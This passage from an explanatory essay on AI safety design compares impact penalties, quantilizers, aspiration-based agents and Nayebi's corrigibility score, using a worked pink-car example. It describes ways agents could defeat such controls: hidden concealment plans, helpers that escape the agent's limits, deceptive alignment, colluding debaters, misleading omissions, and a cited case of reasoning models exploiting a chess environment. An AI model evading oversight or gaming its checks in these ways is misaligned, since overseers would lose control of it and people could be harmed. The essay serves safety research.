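Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to methods for aligning AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They favor defense in depth, which means using several protections so that people stay safe if some fail. Ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10 percent of cases if their failures always coincided.

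They compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the cheapest techniques are learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
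- Training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process and the reliance on feedback that all three techniques share. Adding one of these techniques to another may therefore reduce the risk much less than their separate failure rates suggest.

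Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjust them. A model that learned early to deceive might get past representation engineering, but a debate could expose it. Debate could fail if the two systems colluded, but that would not affect representation engineering. In Dung and Mai's table, only dangerous generalization clearly causes both to fail. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest.

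These are judgments about largely hypothetical systems, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The table marks each condition as present, absent or unclear, without estimating how likely it is. It is also inconsistent with the text on iterated amplification, a technique in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The text treats deception and collusion as possible problems for this technique, but the table marks both as absent. The analysis does not cover impact measures or mild search, but designers can ask the same question about them.

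### Failures that could defeat both parts

An agent could defeat both an impact penalty and a limit on search by handing the job to another agent. A mild agent may build a helper that searches hard, and a measure with the subagent loophole, such as attainable utility, would not count what the helper does. Arbital compares such an agent to a clever person who eventually gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work.

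Arbital suggests counting the helper's search toward the agent's limit. Building a helper that optimizes hard would then break the limit, but building one as mild as the agent could be acceptable. The same accounting would apply to "daemons", processes inside the agent or its surroundings that begin optimizing on their own. There is no agreed way to do this accounting. Arbital expects progress to come mainly from theory, because these failures seem hard to reproduce in a toy problem.

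Both parts also rely on a well-chosen picture of normal behavior, which is the null policy for the impact penalty and the base distribution for the quantilizer. Suppose designers record everything that happens in one body shop and use the recording for both. The null policy is that the shop paints the car without the agent, and the base distribution is what its painters usually do. If the painters pour used solvent into a river, a plan that includes pouring solvent differs little from the null policy, so its measured impact is low. Such plans are also common in the base distribution, so the quantilizer will often choose one.

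Arbital mentions that both parts may also keep an agent from very good long-term outcomes that are currently unlikely. This shared weakness makes the agent less useful rather than dangerous, but it gives operators a reason to loosen both limits at once.

An impact penalty depends on how much a plan changes the world, while a quantilizer's limit depends on how rare the plan is. A plan therefore gets past both only if the impact measure misses its effects and the plan is common enough for the quantilizer to choose it often.

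| Plan | Impact penalty | Mild search |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the pink car | Misses the harm | Rarely chooses the plan |
| Use self-copying robots that many people already buy | Can count the robots' spread as a large change | Often chooses the plan |
| Build a hard-searching helper outside the agent's control | Misses the helper if it covers only the agent's own abilities | Rarely chooses the plan if people rarely build such helpers |
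| Pour solvent into the river, with one shop as the model for both parts | Misses the harm | Often chooses the plan |

Only the solvent plan defeats both parts without further conditions. The helper defeats both only if the measure has the loophole and people in the base distribution often build such helpers. Designers could penalize changes anywhere in the world, whoever causes them, which would cover the helper's actions as well as the agent's. They could also draw the null policy and the base distribution from different sources, making it less likely that one bad recording corrupts both. Since these steps reduce the shared causes of failure, they may be worth more than further refining either part alone.

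### Whether computer security is the right model

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the comparison with computer security is misleading. He says that machine learning is a field of its own, with results that surprise people inside and outside it, and that intuitions from security or rocketry are poor guides to it.

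Pope thinks the main difference is that training an AI to have good values usually involves no intelligent opponent. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. The training process does not adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent, but he wants researchers to avoid creating one. He thinks a method able to withstand every level of hostile intelligence is "probably impossible" and unnecessary.

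A commenter agreed that training is not an enemy, but replied that it is a search over possible programs for one that scores well, so designers have to think about what the search will find. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky similarly argues for borrowing from security because a system smarter than its designers may find unforeseen ways to optimize whatever it is optimizing.

Pope's 99 percent figure refers to training runs, while an impact measure has to evaluate plans. As in the car example, a measure that is right about 99.9 percent of ordinary behavior can fail completely when a maximizer chooses the plan, even if there is no opponent.

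Pope responds that people have breaking points too, but they try to avoid situations, such as torture, that would make them act against their morals. An AI that acquired good values in training and wanted to keep them could likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt them. This is a reasonable hope for an AI that cares about what its designers intended. It does not help with a maximizer whose score contains a flawed impact measure, because that agent will exploit the flaws that raise its score.

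As evidence, Pope observed in 2023 that users were putting pressure on ChatGPT's safeguards, but the model did not try to break them itself. In a later experiment, however, reasoning models exploited flaws in a chess environment after researchers told them to win. This shows that a system can search for loopholes without a hostile user, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

Pope's objection is therefore stronger against the demand for a perfect measure than against limiting the search. If safety comes from not creating a system that looks for flaws, designers have good reason to avoid maximizers, whether or not they see this as a security problem.

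### Whether the standard is too high

Another objection is that no impact measure will ever be perfect, and waiting for one would delay protections that could already help. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can reliably prevent a catastrophe, partly because every technique depends on people who write faulty code and on devices that break. They prefer using several imperfect layers to searching for one dependable solution.

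A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, had worked as a fraud prevention consultant. In the commenter's experience, big companies lose some money to fraud every year and could lose less if they adopted everything security experts recommend, but they don't because the losses are a tiny share of their costs. The commenter pointed out that the world's financial system has not collapsed, although its defenses have known weaknesses.

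The comparison works for failures that are small and frequent enough to learn from. A company can count last year's losses and tighten its checks if they have risen. The commenter also asked whether fraudsters were about to suddenly become more numerous and powerful, and accepted that losses a hundred times larger would put a company out of business. An agent that converts all reachable matter leaves nobody to adjust the checks, and a more capable agent may find flaws in the checks that earlier agents could not.

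Yudkowsky's essay calls simple defenses "often good ideas" and recommends fallbacks as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. But it rejects relying on a stack of weak defenses with nothing sound at the center. In its example, an amateur encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in a row, trusting that nobody could break them all, and an intern at the US National Security Agency breaks the whole stack in an afternoon.

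The objection is harder to answer when it concerns known flaws. Researchers have found failures in every impact measure described so far, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid all of them. That restriction makes sense for an agent powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but not for the agents in the grid worlds, which could do no real damage and helped researchers find where the measures fail. The rule's strictness should therefore depend on what the agent could do if a part failed, and people could disagree about how strict it should be for systems between these extremes.

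Rough layers can still be worth adding, but only if designers don't use them as an excuse to lower the standard elsewhere. If an impact measure fails 10 percent of the time, adding an independent limit on search that fails half the time would cut the risk to 5 percent. If the limit on search also failed only 10 percent of the time, the risk would be 1 percent. But if designers then let the measure's failure rate rise to 50 percent, the risk would go back up to 5 percent.

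Some advocates of N-version programming made that excuse openly. Knight and Leveson cite arguments that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would compensate. One proposal was to skip elaborate development procedures and get the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

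## Designs that join a low-impact penalty to mild search

Arbital suggests that an agent with a small, achievable goal, an impact penalty and mild search would probably just paint the car and stop. Such an agent could be a quantilizer whose score is the chance of a pink car minus 0.01 times the measured impact. The penalized maximizer uses the same score, so the concealment again ranks first, followed by the careful job, the ordinary job and the conversion of matter.

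With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the full shares of ordinary behavior that go to hiding the car (0.001) and to the careful job (0.0989), plus a share of 0.0001 from the ordinary job. It therefore does the careful job 98.9 percent of the time, hides the car 1 percent, and does the ordinary job 0.1 percent. The expected harm is 0.989 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 3, or about 11.

| Agent | Car ends up pink | Usual choice | Expected harm |
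|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property: plain maximizer | 99.9999% | Conversion of matter | 1,000,000,000 |
| Mild only: 0.1-quantilizer scored on the task | 96.0% | Careful job | 1,000,011 |
| Low impact only: maximizer with a penalty | 97% | Concealment | 1,000 |
| Both: 0.1-quantilizer with a penalty | 96.0% | Careful job | 11 |

The penalty puts the conversion of matter at the bottom of the ranking, so the quantilizer never picks it. The concealment is still at the top, but mild search ensures that the agent chooses it at most ten times as often as people do. The combined agent's success rate is one percentage point lower than the penalized maximizer's, and it causes about a ninetieth as much harm.

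The two parts also provide separate safeguards if the agent can build a helper that searches hard. The penalty discourages building the helper if the impact measure counts the helper's effects. If the measure omits those effects and building the helper scores best, an agent that maximizes the penalized score would always build it, but the combined agent would rarely do so, as long as building such helpers is rare in ordinary behavior.

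### How mild the search has to be

The result depends on q:

| q | Ordinary job | Careful job | Concealment | Conversion of matter | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 100,004 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% | 0% | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 101 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |

At q = 0.001, the agent always chooses concealment, which exploits the penalty's flaw, and does as much harm as the penalized maximizer. At q = 1, the penalty has no effect, because the agent copies ordinary behavior, including the conversion of matter once in 10,000 jobs. Setting q = 0.9999 would cut the expected harm from 100,004 to 3.8, because the penalty ranks that conversion last and the agent drops the worst ten-thousandth of ordinary behavior.

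The drop to 11 happens because the penalty scores the conversion of matter correctly. The quantilizer theorem does not predict this improvement. At q = 0.1 it still allows ten times the harm of ordinary behavior, or about a million units, because it assumes nothing about whether the score is correct.

### Impact budgets

Designers could also replace the penalty with an impact budget, an upper limit on a plan's measured impact, so that nobody has to choose a weight λ. With a budget of 1, the agent considers only the careful job and the concealment. If it then searches hard for the best chance of success, it always hides the car, because concealment has a 0.97 chance of success and the careful job has 0.96. The same happens with any budget from 0.1 to just under a million. With less than 0.1 the agent can do nothing, and with a million or more it converts all reachable matter.

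Searching mildly for success but hard for low impact fails too. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of a pink car, then picks the accepted plan with the lowest measured impact. This agent also ends up hiding the car. The search therefore has to be mild over the whole score, including impact.

Designers also have to count the budget as selection, because two limits that each look mild can add up to a fairly hard search. Only about a tenth of ordinary behavior fits within a budget of 1. An agent that draws at random from that tenth hides the car 1 percent of the time. If it draws only from the best tenth of the plans within the budget, ranked by chance of success, it is choosing from about a hundredth of ordinary behavior and hides the car 10 percent of the time.

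### Restricting the guarantee

Mild search limits everything an agent does, including its useful work. Taylor's paper on quantilizers describes a variant, targeted-impact quantilizing, that might limit useful work less. According to MIRI, designers would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. The agent might then gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

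*Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it is unclear where the improvement comes from. Taylor's section on targeted impact ends with the same condition as her section on ordinary quantilizing, so the two seem to give the same algorithm. The post suggests that this may be a misunderstanding and asks for an explanation, but the commenters discussed other points.

An invented scheme, which may differ from Taylor's, shows how a narrower guarantee could help. Designers who want protection only from harm outside a laboratory could group plans by their effects outside it. The agent could pick the best plan within a group, but it must not make any group more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behavior. If one plan in a billion cures cancer, and a tenth of all plans share its outside effects, a 0.1-quantilizer of this kind could choose the cure every time, while an ordinary one would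 choose it at most once in 100 million attempts.

The scheme gets this gain by searching hard within each group, so it depends on the sorting being right. Suppose the designers put the concealment in the same group as the careful job, because neither leaves paint on the neighbors' property. A 0.1-quantilizer scored on the task would then hide the car 99.9 percent of the time. Similarly, if the designers put a plan that builds a helper in a common group, the agent can choose that plan as often as the group's limit allows.

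### Making safe plans easy to find

In 2017, Armstrong suggested pairing quantilizers with an idea from his work on low impact: arranging the surroundings so that the agent has an easy and safe way to do its job. His example is an agent that gains utility from one paperclip and none from any more. The designers leave simple machinery for melting and stretching steel within reach of its manipulator arms. People could work out how to make a paperclip with it, so they can be fairly confident that at least one safe plan scores well. Armstrong expects many similar plans to be safe too, so choosing at random among high-scoring plans would be reasonable.

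In the car example, suppose the designers leave dust sheets beside the car, and this swaps the shares of the two honest jobs, so that the careful job makes up 0.9 of ordinary behavior and the ordinary job 0.0989. The designers can then raise q from 0.1 to 0.9 and still get a pink car 96 percent of the time. For a quantilizer scored only on the task, the expected harm falls from about a million to about 111,000. For one also penalized for impact, it falls from 11 to about 2. Making safe plans common lets designers use a milder search with almost no loss in performance.

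Armstrong also considered a different cutoff, in which the agent picks among plans that score close to the maximum possible. This suits a capped utility function, because the designers know the maximum. But the result can be sensitive to the margin. If the agent in the car example accepts any chance of success within 0.04 of 1, it behaves like the 0.1-quantilizer scored on the task. With a margin of 0.03, only the plans involving concealment and the conversion of matter remain, and the expected harm is about 91 million. Armstrong acknowledged that this version is more likely than an ordinary quantilizer to be left with only harmful plans.

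The method works best for jobs that people already know how to do safely, and it relies on their judgment that a safe plan exists. If the equipment makes the direct way of doing the job common enough, plans that involve building a helper become a smaller share of the plans the agent chooses from, though the agent can still choose them.

### Aiming for a range

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) presents designs from SatisfIA, a research project on agents that try to land within an acceptable range instead of getting as much as possible. The user sets the target or range, which is called an "aspiration". For example, SatisfIA would have a climate-managing system keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, an aspiration-based agent can have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

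The simplest version aims for a single average value. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) points out that an agent could meet such a target by choosing at random between two extremes. An agent asked to restore the preindustrial climate on average might toss a weighted coin to decide whether to cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

Their algorithm instead lets the agent use moderate actions. The agent first works out the lowest and highest average totals that it could still achieve from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

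1. For each action, it sets a target as close as possible to its current target, within the range that the action allows.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal to the current target.
4. It acts, observes the new state, and moves its target to the same relative position within the new state's range.

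In one example, an agent aims to get an average of 2.5 apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transportation, which gets it there two times out of three. The market sells packs of three apples, and the agent can buy one or two packs.

If the agent's two candidate actions are staying home and walking, their targets are 0 and 3. The agent walks with a probability of 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples. If the agent considers public transportation, which allows averages from 2 to 4, it can choose that action with certainty. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so when the agent reaches the market, it aims for 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It buys one pack three times out of four and two packs otherwise, for an overall average of 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

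Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the algorithm meets its target on average if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. A single run can still miss. For example, an agent that wants one apple over two days, and can buy at most one a day, may toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy one. Half the time, it will end up with either none or two.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to several measures at once. A user could ask for at least a 95 percent chance of a pink car and at most a 1 percent chance of paint on the neighbor's car. The second condition works like an impact budget for one named side effect. At each step the agent freely picks one candidate from all its actions, along with others that can pull the average back toward the target. It then gives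 the first candidate the highest probability the target allows.

### Choosing safely among plans that meet the target

An agent with a target range could still meet it by converting all reachable matter, as could Armstrong's doubly-bounded satisficer. Dima and colleagues therefore have the agent favor safer actions among the acceptable ones. One of their criteria is disordering potential, which is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its new position. Another is how far the agent's behavior departs from a default, such as what people do in similar tasks.

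They advise against minimizing any of these criteria strictly. The agent should instead pick actions at random, with better scores making an action more likely:

chance of an action ∝ exp(−β × weighted sum of its safety criteria)

A small β makes the choice nearly random, and a large β makes it close to strict minimization. This applies mild search to the safety measure as well as the task. An impact budget does not do this when the agent searches hard within it.

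Heitzig gives a small example of what strict minimization can do. An agent has a week to bring home 14 apples, and it can gather or eat at most six a day. He tried two simple measures meant to steer it away from extreme actions. With one, the agent gathered six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. With the other, it did nothing for four days, gathered two on the fifth, and then had to gather six on each of the last two. Choosing more randomly would make the extreme days less certain, but both measures would still account for only one step ahead.

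The car example shows how much the outcome depends on the agent's default behavior. Suppose the target is a 95 to 97 percent chance of success, β is 1, and measured impact is the only safety criterion. With the penalty, the agent has practically no chance of converting matter. But the formula starts from a distribution in which every action is equally likely, so the agent hides the car 68 percent of the time, and the expected harm is 685 units.

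Adding the criterion for departing from a default, with a weight of 1, multiplies each action's chance by its share of default behavior. If the default is ordinary behavior, the agent hides the car only 1.1 percent of the time, and the expected harm falls to about 13. The aspiration-based agent is then nearly as safe as the quantilizer with an impact penalty, because both rely on a trusted distribution. Randomness gives much less protection without one.

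Dima and colleagues tested the algorithm's computational demands. In small random environments, the number of attempts needed to set up the algorithm seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. That suggests the method could handle many measures at once, but the tests did not measure how much harm the agents would avoid.

An aspiration-based agent can also give subtasks to other agents. In the framework of Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, the second agent is part of the first one's environment and reports back when it finishes. The first agent could give it a target range, but the algorithm doesn't require it to search mildly. An upper limit again removes some of the reason to build a maximizer. Disordering potential could miss a powerful second agent if the first could predict its behavior but not redirect it, because the second agent would then add little unpredictability.

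The agent loses little performance by not exceeding the range if the range covers everything the user wants. For an open-ended task such as finding the best possible drug, the user would have to decide in advance what counts as good enough. A modest-looking range can also cause conflict. One reader of the project's posts objected that an agent told to make a few trillion paperclips might still try to eliminate anyone who could stop it. The respondent agreed that the system would also have to reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps by submitting its plans to a human jury.

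### Ranked objectives without mild search

Designers can also surround the impact term with other safety terms and let the agent maximize the total. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach to build a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent's score has five parts, from most to least important:

1. Deference: the agent proposes an action and waits for a person's approval.
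2. Switch access: the off-switch keeps working.
3. Truthfulness: everything that the agent says is true.
4. Low impact: the agent preserves its ability to pursue other goals, using a version of attainable utility for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world.
5. Usefulness: the agent does its task.

The score is a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights that keep the task from outweighing the safety terms. For the impact term, the condition is:

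weight of impact × c > 2 × B × weight of the task

Here B is the largest absolute value the task term can take, and c is the smallest loss on the impact term that must outweigh any gain on the task. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, the impact term must have more than 20 times the weight of the task term.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Every policy that maximizes the score waits, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth and reduces the impact term to its minimum. The agent therefore fully optimizes its impact score, like the agent that hides the pink car.

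The other terms might catch the concealment, because a person who understood the plan would refuse to approve it. But the truthfulness term penalizes false statements, not omissions, so the person might approve the paint job without learning about the rest of the plan.

Later theorems allow for small errors, but these are not a form of mildness. In the single-round case, the chance of a safety failure is at most:

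C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

C depends on the gaps between the weights, and the planning error is how far the agent's average score falls short of the best possible. With C = 0.5 and errors of 0.02 each, the chance of failure is at most 5 percent. A deliberately milder agent would usually have a larger planning error, which would weaken the guarantee.

As stated, the theorem also requires the scoring error to be small in every possible case, although the paper's abstract mentions mean squared error, which can stay low even when a rare plan gets a very wrong score. An impact measure that misjudges the concealment by almost 1,000 violates this requirement, so the theorem does not cover the kind of flaw that mild search is meant to contain.

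The guarantee for many rounds has a further restriction. It uses a discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values the next round compared with the present one, and requires every safety margin to exceed:

2 × (sum of the weighted limits on all five terms) × γ / (1 − γ)

The margin for impact is always smaller than the impact weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight because three terms have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. Reinforcement learning for long tasks normally uses values close to 1. Even at γ = 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of failure grows about tenfold with each round, so the theorem offers little assurance about an agent that works for long.

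When agents build other agents, Nayebi requires each new agent to have the same five terms. This is stronger than hoping the first agent will have a reason to pass them on, but someone has to enforce it. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if a certain program finishes running and otherwise does nothing. Predicting the behavior of every such agent would require a general method for telling whether programs ever finish, which cannot exist. It is feasible, however, to check for misbehavior within a fixed number of steps.

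The design probably reduces performance more than the combined quantilizer does in the car example. The agent has to wait for approval of each action, and it must give up any gain in its task to avoid an impact loss of c or more. If curing cancer changed the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals by that much, the agent would prefer a plan that left the disease alone. Nayebi suggests ways to compute all five terms in current language models, but names longer tasks and open-ended sets of actions as unsolved problems.

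Designers could add mildness by quantilizing over Nayebi's score instead of maximizing it. If at least a tenth of the plans in the base distribution wait for approval, and these plans score far enough above the rest, they fill the top tenth, so a 0.1-quantilizer would always wait. It would also be at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to choose a plan whose impact has been misjudged, whereas Nayebi's maximizer has no such limit.
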